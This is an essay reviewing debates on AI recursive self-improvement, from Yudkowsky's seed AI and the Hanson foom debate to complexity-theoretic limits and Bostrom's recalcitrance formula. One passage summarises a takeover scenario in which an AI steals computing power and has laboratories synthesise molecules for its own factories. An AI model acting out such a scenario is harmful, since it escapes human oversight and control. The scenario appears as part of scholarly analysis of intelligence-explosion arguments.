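| Third | It can invent and test new methods, whether or not they are good | It usually has some left to try, but only humans can open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, while nearly all the progress comes from human creativity |
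| Fourth | It can trace how its code produces its intelligence, and add to that | Its own improvements sometimes reveal new kinds | Both make the same kinds of improvement, and humans are better or have more time |

An AI can be further along in one column than in another. Yudkowsky's test for the second epoch of understanding used a stack, a store of data in which the last item in is the first one out. A programmer can build a stack as a row of adjacent memory cells or as a chain in which each item points to the next. The AI would have to work out for itself what the two have in common. Yudkowsky thought no system in 2002 could do this, but language models now routinely explain what they share.

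They have also moved a long way down the last column, to roughly the third or fourth epoch of shared work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take people four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take twelve hours. It describes models that build and train their successors unaided as a future possibility.

### The ladder question

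Yudkowsky's epochs stop short of the point where an AI would no longer need its programmers. Whether it could ever reach that point depends on what he called the ladder question, which is whether an AI that uses up the improvements it can see from one rung will have risen far enough to reach the next, where it can see new ones. He also compared the process to dominoes. People have some feeling for what happens when one domino falls, but here the result depends on how all the others are arranged.

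A little arithmetic makes the question sharper, though the 2002 paper contains none. Yudkowsky's earlier Transcend Point, where each gain makes possible another at least as large, fits a simple formula. If one improvement is worth 1 point and each gain triggers further gains worth k times its own size, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. Gains that halve each time have a k of 0.5 and a total of 2, while a k of 0.9 gives 10. From the Transcend Point on, k is 1 or more and the sum has no limit. In Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds itself up by 20% and then by 3%, k is 0.15, and nearly all the benefit comes from the first pass. Physicists use the same sum for nuclear reactors, where k is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off.

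A new sense could affect this sum in two ways. It might add a single gain without changing k. If k is 0.5, a sense worth 1 point then yields 2 points in total. An infrared camera on a kitchen robot would normally work this way, because handling pans better does not help the robot write software. Or the sense might add nothing at first but raise k. If it raised k from 0.5 to 0.9, the total gain from the AI's next 1-point improvement would rise from 2 points to 10. Raising k by the same amount from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the total only from about 1.1 points to 2, so a sense that raises k is worth much more to a system that already improves itself well.

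The sense for code is the obvious candidate for the second kind, since the AI would use it in every later round of rewriting. Other senses could qualify too. If an AI designed computer chips, an infrared camera that showed where they overheated would help it build faster hardware for itself. But a sense for code would have little effect on k if reading code were only a small part of the work.

There is no reason for k, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one, to stay constant, since an AI would probably find its easiest improvements first. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.2 each round. The gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05, and then they stop. The total is about 5.2, even though the first round looked like the start of an explosion. A new sense or a better method of design might raise k again for a while. The sum also leaves out time, so progress could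 be slow even with k above 1 if every round took ten years. It also leaves out the objection that a system which only rewrites itself gains no new information.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would not spend long at the human level, though he did not claim to know at what level an AI could start improving without human help or how fast it would then progress. He reasoned that humans were simply the first species clever enough to ask such questions, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a limit on all possible minds fell exactly at their level. This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop at the human level in particular, but it does not help determine whether k exceeds 1. A process with a k of 0.9 also stops somewhere, and that point could be well below human ability or far above it.

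### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

By the time the paper appeared in print in 2007, many AI researchers believed that a machine could not go on improving itself without limit, and they called the idea that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall examined the idea that year and agreed that the experimental record so far supported the sceptics. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside the area their designers had defined, and the more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. He included AM and EURISKO, which had come closest to the goal but then stopped making progress.

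Hall asked whether there might still be some level of ability, which he called universality, at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit. He took the name from computing, where even a simple computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Being able to build one's equal isn't enough for universality, because humans might one day build an AI as intelligent as a human, and that AI might build another, without either AI surpassing human intelligence.

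He also distinguished universality from speed. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast and could take a college course in ten minutes. This assumes that computing power doubles every year. With Yudkowsky's figure of eighteen months, the gain would be about a hundredfold. A faster mind of the same kind would get much more done, but it might still reach the same limit.

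One argument against universality is that chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it, and that human learning goes through set phases and then settles down. A more technical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from two points, but it will never learn a curve. If fast learning always requires strong assumptions, then a learner fast enough to be useful must also be limited.

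On the other side, Hall cited the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal method for finding any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method in full, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, which would rule out a proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. He also argued that evolution searches and builds much as AM did, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it produced people, something must keep the search manageable as its products grow more complex, and programmers might be able to copy that mechanism. Neither argument covers a mind that has only its own code to work with, because Solomonoff's method predicts from data that somebody supplies, and in evolution every change is tested in the world.

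Hall found the example of science most convincing. A scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, and may cling to a wrong idea, but the scientific community replaces its members and changes its assumptions, as geologists eventually did when they accepted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Hall saw no upper bound on what such a community could learn. He concluded that universality is possible, because if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, they could build a community of them.

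This is a reasonable answer to the inductive bias argument, because a community can hold many biases at once and keep those that work. But it supports a different claim from Yudkowsky's. In Yudkowsky's terms, science is weak self-improvement, because knowledge grows while brains stay the same. Scientists also find out which biases work by checking them against the world, often with instruments such as telescopes and microscopes that gave people new senses. The history of science is therefore poor evidence for what a system could achieve by rewriting itself, but fairly good evidence for what it could gain from new sensory channels.

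Hall was calmer about the future than Yudkowsky. He argued that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people feared. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming has turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI does well. His calculation of speed also weakens the case for a long delay, since one research-level AI running a thousand times as fast could do much of a community's work.

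In the 2007 paper, Hall even partly conceded the case for a sense for code. He thought that a properly structured AI would probably be a better programmer than a human of otherwise similar ability. He was more sceptical in his essay on the codic cortex, which appears among posts from November and December 2009 in the Foresight Institute's archive. He doubted there that an AI could have a special organ for programming that was much more efficient than the rest of its mind. The two views are consistent if he expected only a modest advantage.

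In the Foresight Institute essay, Hall added that an AI could match the average human and still be no use at improving itself, because the average human knows nothing about how an AI works. It would have to outdo a whole profession of very clever people, each specialising in one of thousands of techniques. He also disputed that immunity to boredom is an advantage. He told a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of code a day until he learned about loops, which make a computer repeat an instruction that is written only once. On this view, boredom drives an intelligent mind to build a tool for the dull part. An AI could presumably notice that it was repeating itself without minding, but without some such signal it would waste its speed.

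### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could pull far ahead by improving itself, and he took his evidence from the history of tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky, most of which took place on a blog in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

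Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help make one another, so that improving one leads to improvements in the next and eventually back to the first. The company plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such cycles are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had been large enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

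Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why, if this need stopped Engelbart, it would not also stop a small team of AIs.

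In another post Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One is "lumpy design", meaning that quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Information leaks matter too, because rivals can copy what works. A sense for code would give its first owner a large lead if it depended on one crucial idea that was easy to keep secret. If it needed thousands of separate feature detectors, many people would have to contribute, and the benefits would spread.

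Yudkowsky partly agreed with Hanson. In his 2002 paper he complained of "physics envy" in AI, the search for a single simple principle behind intelligence, and he expected a mind to need an enormous amount of specific machinery. But Hanson expected a whole economy of toolmakers to supply that machinery, while Yudkowsky expected the AI to take over the work once the programmers had built enough of a mind to start it.

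Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added some of his own, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its work or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's project was weak self-improvement by Yudkowsky's 2002 definitions, because the tools improved but the brains that designed them did not. If tools could take over at most a fifth of the team's work, perfect tools would have raised its output by only a quarter, and the cycle would then have ended. An AI that improved its own reasoning would be improving how the other four-fifths was done.

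Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why past successes should help AIs more than they help human teams with tools. His doubt has some merit. Yudkowsky's explanation of why Engelbart's cycle ended is good, but it doesn't show that an AI's cycle would continue. The AI would still need the thousands of small insights. It might produce them quickly by itself, or have to wait for each one to prove useful to somebody, as human toolmakers do.

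They also disagreed about the best historical example of a redesigned mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains differ in design from chimpanzee brains, and that this difference mattered a great deal. Hanson thought it was a one-time gain that came from letting people accumulate culture. Hall's paper cites relevant research that Neanderthal technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, although Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours. Since size alone was evidently not enough, Hall inferred that modern humans had a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked.

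That evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that design matters, but it doesn't decide between him and Hanson. A small change in the brain followed by rapid growth in knowledge would appear whether humans had become better general learners or had become able to pass on what they learned. If Hanson was right, an AI can't repeat the gain, because culture already exists and the AI would join it like everyone else. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to test how much of a subject a mind could learn without the human record of it.

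## 2008 to 2023: can a system get smarter without new information?

Hanson doubted that an AI working alone would get far ahead. In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a member of the SL4 mailing list on future technology, asked whether such an AI could improve at all if it learned nothing from outside. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney 2008), he invited readers to describe a simulated world, however simple, in which agents make themselves more intelligent, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The agents had to work out for themselves how to improve, without taking outside advice or using an outside test to select among random changes.

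His list of arguments against the possibility began with "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." A Turing machine is an idealised computer. If the claim is true and more intelligence requires more complexity, a system that only rewrites itself can never exceed its starting intelligence, and any further gain must come through its senses. This is the strongest argument for new senses over self-modification.

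Mahoney also estimated that human genes carry about 10 million bits of information and that a brain can learn roughly a billion. He counted the small genetic figure in favour of self-improvement, because a design that short might be simple enough for its owner to understand. But the two figures also support the opposing view, since they imply that people take in a hundred times as much information from the world as they inherit.

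### What a program can print

The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern, so the program has to contain all of them. Changing the programming language alters these figures by no more than a fixed amount. A program is also a string, so it has a complexity too.

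Suppose a program p prints a program q. One way to describe q is to give the shortest description of p and add the instruction "run this and keep what it prints". That instruction has the same length, c, whatever p and q are. So, writing K for complexity,

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the general bound K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for any computable process f applied to any string x.

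The millionth generation can be described by starting with p and repeating the same step a million times. Only the number of repeats is new, and writing down a number n takes about log₂ n bits. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so a million generations add about 20 bits, rather than the 100 million they could add if each one contributed another c of 100 bits.

A machine can actually gain those few bits. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, imagined a machine that copies itself and raises a model number by one each time. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so eventually a copy must need a longer description than the first machine did. Mahoney's claim is therefore false as he worded it, and McCabe (2008) supplied the correct bound in the same thread. The correction doesn't help self-improvement much, because only the model number changes from copy to copy.

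Five days after his first message, Mahoney tried to build the model he had asked for. An agent would make a randomly altered copy of itself, the two would play chess, and the loser would die. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. He saw two problems. A copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and the agents might solve chess, which would leave nothing to improve. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid the second problem, but he pointed out that people believe factoring is hard only because many have failed to find a fast method. He concluded that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

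By September he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper that defined the idea. Yampolskiy restates the definitions in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). A goal is a rule that scores a program's output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it runs. Roughly, one program improves on another if it has the same goal and scores higher in the same time. A recursively self-improving program prints an improved version of itself, which prints a further improvement, and so on without end.

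A trivial program can satisfy this if its score is the size of the number it prints. The first version prints t after running for t seconds, the second prints 2t, and the third prints 3t. Each version scores higher than the one before, forever, without adding any knowledge. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's result that the complexity of the n-th version grows no faster than log n, and takes it to mean that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

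Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because computers have no firm line between program and data. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish a self-improving program from any other program with a goal. He explained that he meant improvement that uses only information present at the start. He accepted books on how to write books as an example, but excluded machine learning, education and evolution. This excludes nearly every process known to have produced intelligence, so a proof that self-improvement in his sense is limited would not apply to most of the ways an AI might improve.

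Yampolskiy adds a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of how it solved the problem, so the program could solve it all along. The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything the program might eventually turn into, which would also mean that a newborn can do calculus because it might later learn how.

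### What processing can do with an observation

The bound on complexity concerns a system with no input. A second result applies to a system that has observed something and can now only think about it. Let W be some fact about the world, X the observation, and Y anything the system computes from X. The data-processing inequality is

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It holds because anyone who has X can calculate Y, so any guess that Y supports was available from X already.

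A blurred photograph of a car's number plate might leave one digit equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Software that sharpens the picture may show a crisp 8, but sharpening does not add the one bit of information needed to tell which digit it is. The kitchen robot had the same problem with its identical-looking pans. If the software has learned from thousands of other plates that 8 is more common, its guess will be better than chance, but it will also have used observations of those plates. The inequality still holds when X includes those observations.

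*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that this limit still applies to a system that prefers short explanations. The preference can help the system choose well between explanations that fit the data equally, but the data still provide no evidence for one over another.

This is a sounder argument for new senses than the one from complexity, because it needs no assumption about what intelligence is. It is also narrower, since it applies only to facts that could have been otherwise, such as a digit on a plate. A system can still work out what follows from facts it already has and use its conclusions to choose its next observation.

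### Short programs and long computations

Yudkowsky answered the complexity argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* in November 2008. He accepted that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, but denied that this has much to do with how capable the system is.

Part of Yudkowsky's case is that the measure behaves strangely, because a single item can be more complex than a whole list that contains it. Given enough time, a program of about forty characters can print every thousand-digit number in turn. A program that prints just one of them, picked at random, usually needs more than 400 characters because it has to contain the number. Yudkowsky's own example is the universe. Its entire history might follow from 500 bits of physical law, but a description of Earth alone would also have to specify where in that history to look.

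He then imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner's complexity is no greater than the program's, however intricate the winner is. A few million random changes to the winner's biology would greatly increase its complexity, but nobody would expect them to make it smarter.

Yudkowsky also addressed a real link between complexity and ability. No program can determine which programs eventually stop among all those up to a size well beyond its own complexity, so greater complexity raises a ceiling on what a solver can do. But he thought real solvers would fall far below that ceiling, and wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states could settle the question for all machines with up to 50. He accepted that a mind without senses would eventually reach a limit, which he put at the level of a civilization filling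 an unimaginably large simulated universe, though he added that the limit might come sooner on a laptop.

Yudkowsky also argued that senses are little help with mathematics, since a closed system with unlimited memory could imagine every experience it might have and its own reaction to each. This ignores time as completely as the argument he was attacking. The two prime factors of an enormous number contain no information that the number did not already determine, but a mathematician who is given them can check them with one multiplication and might otherwise have spent centuries looking. Because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for time, it understates the value of both thinking and outside help.

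McCabe had made a similar point about hardware in June. The complexity of a billion personal computers together is within a few orders of magnitude of the complexity of one, but the gap in computing power is much larger.

John von Neumann's work on machines that build machines does not contradict the theorem, because he used "complexity" in a different sense. Yampolskiy's longer paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity*, quotes von Neumann's view that automata above a critical size can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities" than themselves. Von Neumann had no exact definition of complexity, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* explains that he used the word for an ability to do "very difficult and involved things". A machine's descendants can gain this kind of complexity while their shortest description hardly changes.

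DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, shows the difference in practice. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games. The rules and the learning method are short, so the trained network has a low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it is large and plays better than any human. Its complexity is practically the same after one practice game as after a billion.

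Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing time into account. For a set of data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data, so the second term counts the bits it fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn from the data. For the best program, the second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

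Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Patterns appear that travel across the grid like objects. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell, but one with limited time does better to learn what kinds of object there are and how each behaves. The resulting model is longer than the rules that produced everything in it, and in this sense computation does create information. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a given task. They can also prove only modest growth in epiplexity, so the case that this growth explains systems like AlphaZero depends more on experiments.

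### The argument returns in 2023

In 2023 a Twitter user called @atroyn used the complexity argument against any recursive self-improvement. @atroyn reasoned that intelligence is the ability to predict the world, so a more intelligent program must express more of the world's complexity and must be more complex itself. On this argument, no program can print a more intelligent one because no program can print one more complex than itself.

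The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues that better predictors need not be more complex. An ideal reasoner could be a fairly short program, while a bad one can be extremely complex because a full description must include all its peculiar mistakes. One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred observed points and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a curve.

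If every number takes 32 bits and each point needs a time and two coordinates, the first program stores 9,600 bits and the second stores 160. The first could turn itself into the second by fitting a curve to its own data. It would then predict the ball's flight better, including the part after the last observation, without any new observations. This is a small but real improvement in a closed loop, though it depends on the earlier observations of the ball.

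Other commenters tried to defend part of the argument. If a program were already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, any more accurate program would have to be at least as long. But a seed AI written by people is unlikely to be the shortest program of its kind. There is also a limit on what a simple program can learn, because a program must be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

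According to a further reply, no successor that an AI designs will know how a hidden coin toss landed, but the AI still has a great deal that it has not yet used. It has not proved every theorem that follows from the axioms it knows or watched every video on the internet, and it could run a million copies of itself working together. Of these, only the videos would bring in new information. Proving the theorems and running the copies take only computing power, and a more efficient program gets more out of the same computing power.

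The theorem limits what a closed system can contain. Such a system cannot acquire a stranger's thousand-digit password, except as one entry in a list of all possible passwords with nothing to mark the right one. But the theorem does not limit how fast the system runs, how many copies of it exist, how many consequences it draws from what it knows, or how well it would learn from later data. Once a system has a camera or an internet connection, each incoming bit can raise the bound. McCabe thought this made the issue moot for real devices, whose input is enormously complex.

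### The alien message and the falling apple

How much a system needs to observe is a separate question, and Yudkowsky thought the answer was very little. His story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the changes as ones and zeros.

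They start with the repetition in the message, which is extensive. Each group of 32 bits closely resembles its neighbours, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they arrange the groups in rows of 512. The result looks like a picture, except that neighbouring groups differ less in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary flat image would not explain. The message ends after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

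After years of study, two theories survive: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a step in a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, researchers show talented students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later. It matches small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the predictions from the automata. The third grid shows how the movements change, and researchers have to make major revisions to their physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

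Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he wrote, would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but it would take both seriously. One frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. He agreed that finite data limits what anyone can infer, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he thought this limit was far beyond anything in the story. If the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down, half a megabyte is over 8,000 times as much.

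That comparison proves less than it seems to. The limit is the most a bit can rule out, and a bit unrelated to the question rules out nothing. The story can't show how informative real data are, because its author decided which theories the next grid would confirm.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim and accepted part of it. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, and some markings disappear on one side as others appear on the other. An AI might well work out from this that it was seeing a three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple was speeding up. Later frames would quickly become less informative, and the 2,001st would add almost nothing.

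Newton's law of gravity holds that all masses attract each other, but the video doesn't show this. Two apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. If each has a mass of 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal's figure is smaller because of an arithmetic error). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

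Other explanations would fit the video just as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on things. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the video was outside the frame. General relativity would be even harder to infer. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers found by watching the planet through telescopes for a long time.

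titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to work out how an AI might get from these to general relativity. Both pictures were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

Commenters on LessWrong replied that titotal had set the bar too high, since Yudkowsky had said only that the AI would consider general relativity. One argued that the theory might seem no more complicated than Newton's to a mind that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal answered that electromagnetism and the constant speed of light gave Einstein reasons to prefer general relativity, and that three pictures of an apple would not provide those reasons. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and allowed that it might be an overstatement. Another commenter pointed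 out that, as well as the laws of physics, the AI would have to work out that there was a camera and a planet with apples on it, and how these produced the image. Describing all this might take far more bits than describing the laws.

### What the data contain and what the reasoner knows

By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. At a webcam's precision, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same video of an apple. If the AI starts out thinking Newton's theory a thousand times more probable, it will still think so no matter how many frames it sees. Yudkowsky's claim, read narrowly, may still be true, but the video would contribute little. An AI that thought of general relativity would have got it from mathematics, and Yudkowsky himself mentions that Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein used it.

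Forum members have tried small versions of the alien message on one another. In one, a participant received an unexplained file and worked out that it held an image. The participant also worked out how the file had been packaged for transmission, how the pixels were arranged by colour, and even the formula for the noise its maker had added. But the participant already knew how human cameras arrange their colour filters, which an alien would have had to guess.

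In a harder puzzle, *Challenge*, the task is to find the short program that generated a file. The program uses only basic operations such as integer arithmetic, but takes nearly ten minutes to run. Another sensor would not help, because the whole output is already available and the difficulty is in the search. At ten minutes each, testing a million candidate programs would take one computer 19 years, and a system that got better at choosing candidates could save nearly all of that time. By contrast, better reasoning about the apple video reaches its limit early, and only a different instrument will help.

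A language model starts with text describing the results of centuries of experiments, whereas the AI with the webcam was supposed to start from nothing. A model that sees a falling apple can bring up general relativity at once because other people had telescopes and it was trained on what they learned. Such knowledge also makes new instruments more useful. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds, so a mind that had already worked out the theory would know to photograph the stars near the Sun during an eclipse. It would still need the photographs to find out whether the theory was right.

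## 2012 to 2017: dividing capability gain into hardware, algorithms, data and body

The eclipse example shows that an AI may need both reasoning and a new measurement, but it doesn't show which helps more. From 2012, several writers tried to compare the sources of an AI's ability by asking what each depends on and how soon it runs out.

### What each advantage depends on

Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the institute that had published much of Yudkowsky's work, catalogued the advantages of minds that run on computers more systematically than Yudkowsky's 2002 list had. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorted them into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The hardware advantages depend on how fast computers improve, while nearly all the others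 depend on how easily a mind can understand and modify itself.

New senses belong to the self-improvement group. Sotala treats a sensory modality as a special case of a mental module, a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. He suggests that a self-modifying mind might design modules for fields that human senses are poorly suited to, and gives Yudkowsky's sense for code as an example. In support, he cites the software engineer Fred Brooks's complaint that nobody can see a whole program, because any diagram covers only a small part of it.

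Yudkowsky had wanted programmers to build the sense for code first so that the AI could begin work on itself, but in Sotala's catalogue, an AI that can already work on itself builds the sense. Sotala adds that improving a module that designs other modules would have a disproportionate effect. The catalogue has no entry for new sensors such as an infrared camera.

Sotala compares hardware with algorithms by citing a report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved about 43 million times. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The algorithms doubled in speed about every year, while the hardware improved by less than 60% a year. This is one benchmark, and people rather than an AI found the improvements, but it shows how much a change of method can achieve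 without new information. However, a faster algorithm would still produce a bad plan if the factory's sales figures were wrong.

Extra hardware has a limit of its own, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by

1/((1 − f) + f/n)

With f at 90%, a thousand processors make the job just under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as ever.

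Self-improvement might also be slow if nobody can work out how a mind's overall behaviour follows from its parts. Sotala thought an AI could still improve by making thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself and testing them. This would take little self-understanding but would depend on good tests.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use mental work to get more computing power or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He called the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The AI need not be isolated while it reinvests, since earning money to rent servers or building a better chip factory also counts. He therefore dismissed Mahoney's definition of self-improvement, because an AI could invent powerful technology without increasing its own complexity in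 isolation.

The key quantity is again k, the size of the further gains that each gain sets off. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which appeared at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

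An AI's gains also arrive at different speeds. It can rewrite a program or rent a server almost immediately, but building a chip factory takes years. New instruments and experiments would often be similarly slow, though Yudkowsky does not make that comparison. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) later gave each of three feedback loops its own time lag.

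Yudkowsky set out three cases. In the first, k is below 1 because each improvement requires exponentially more work, so work w yields a gain of only log(w). Using base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises the total work to 1,003 and the gain to 3.0013, and the next round adds almost nothing. In the second case, k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the third, the prompt gains alone are enough for an explosion.

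Chess offers some support for the first case. A fixed chess program gains rating only steadily as its computing power grows exponentially. But chess programs had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, so poor returns on one input need not mean poor returns on all. For the third case, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each advance were exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also has the same gap as Hall's argument from evolution, because every change was tested in the world.

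Even his intelligence explosion scenario relies on outside help. The AI rewrites its software, buys or steals computing power, and learns to predict protein structures. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return the finished molecules within 72 hours. The AI uses these molecules to build its own molecular factories. Better thinking lets it get much more out of the laboratories, but it still needs them at the start.

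### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate a simpler formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on the book, states it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

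Suppose an AI with an intelligence score of 100 works only on improving itself, and each month it puts in as many units of effort as its score. If each additional point always takes 10 units, recalcitrance is constant. The first ten points take 100 units, or one month. The AI now puts in 110 units a month, so the next ten points take about 27 days. Its score reaches 200 in roughly seven months and keeps rising faster.

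Now suppose the work needed to gain a point doubles after every ten-point gain. The first ten points still take a month, but the second ten take almost two months and the fifth ten take more than eleven. The AI keeps improving, but too slowly to be called an explosion. It needs about 48 years to reach 200, and the last ten points take 22 of those years.

In these terms, a sense for code might lower the recalcitrance of the AI's software. The robot facing identical-looking pans has infinite recalcitrance until it can measure them in another way.

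The formula has no agreed units, so it is easy to explain any result afterwards by saying that recalcitrance was high or low. *Superintelligence 6* looks for independent evidence in renewable energy. Government funding rose sharply around the time of the 1979 oil crisis, but several measures of technical progress hardly responded. A commenter pointed out that genome sequencing costs, by contrast, fell quickly after funding grew. More effort evidently produces very different amounts of progress in different fields, and we can't tell from either example which field AI resembles.

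Bostrom also used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system does most of the work of improving itself. The reading group's notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, which barely affects how soon they can make the next improvement. A single new ability would usually leave an AI far from crossover unless, like programming, it made up much of the work of improving the AI.

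Bostrom did expect some new abilities to matter. He wrote of possible talents that no human has, as different from ours as interpreting what we see is from general reasoning. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view, a digital mind could have dedicated software as powerful as the human visual system for subjects that people have to reason through slowly. In the terms used here, these abilities are modalities. They would let an AI do things that people can't do in practice, which Bostrom distinguished from doing the same things faster.

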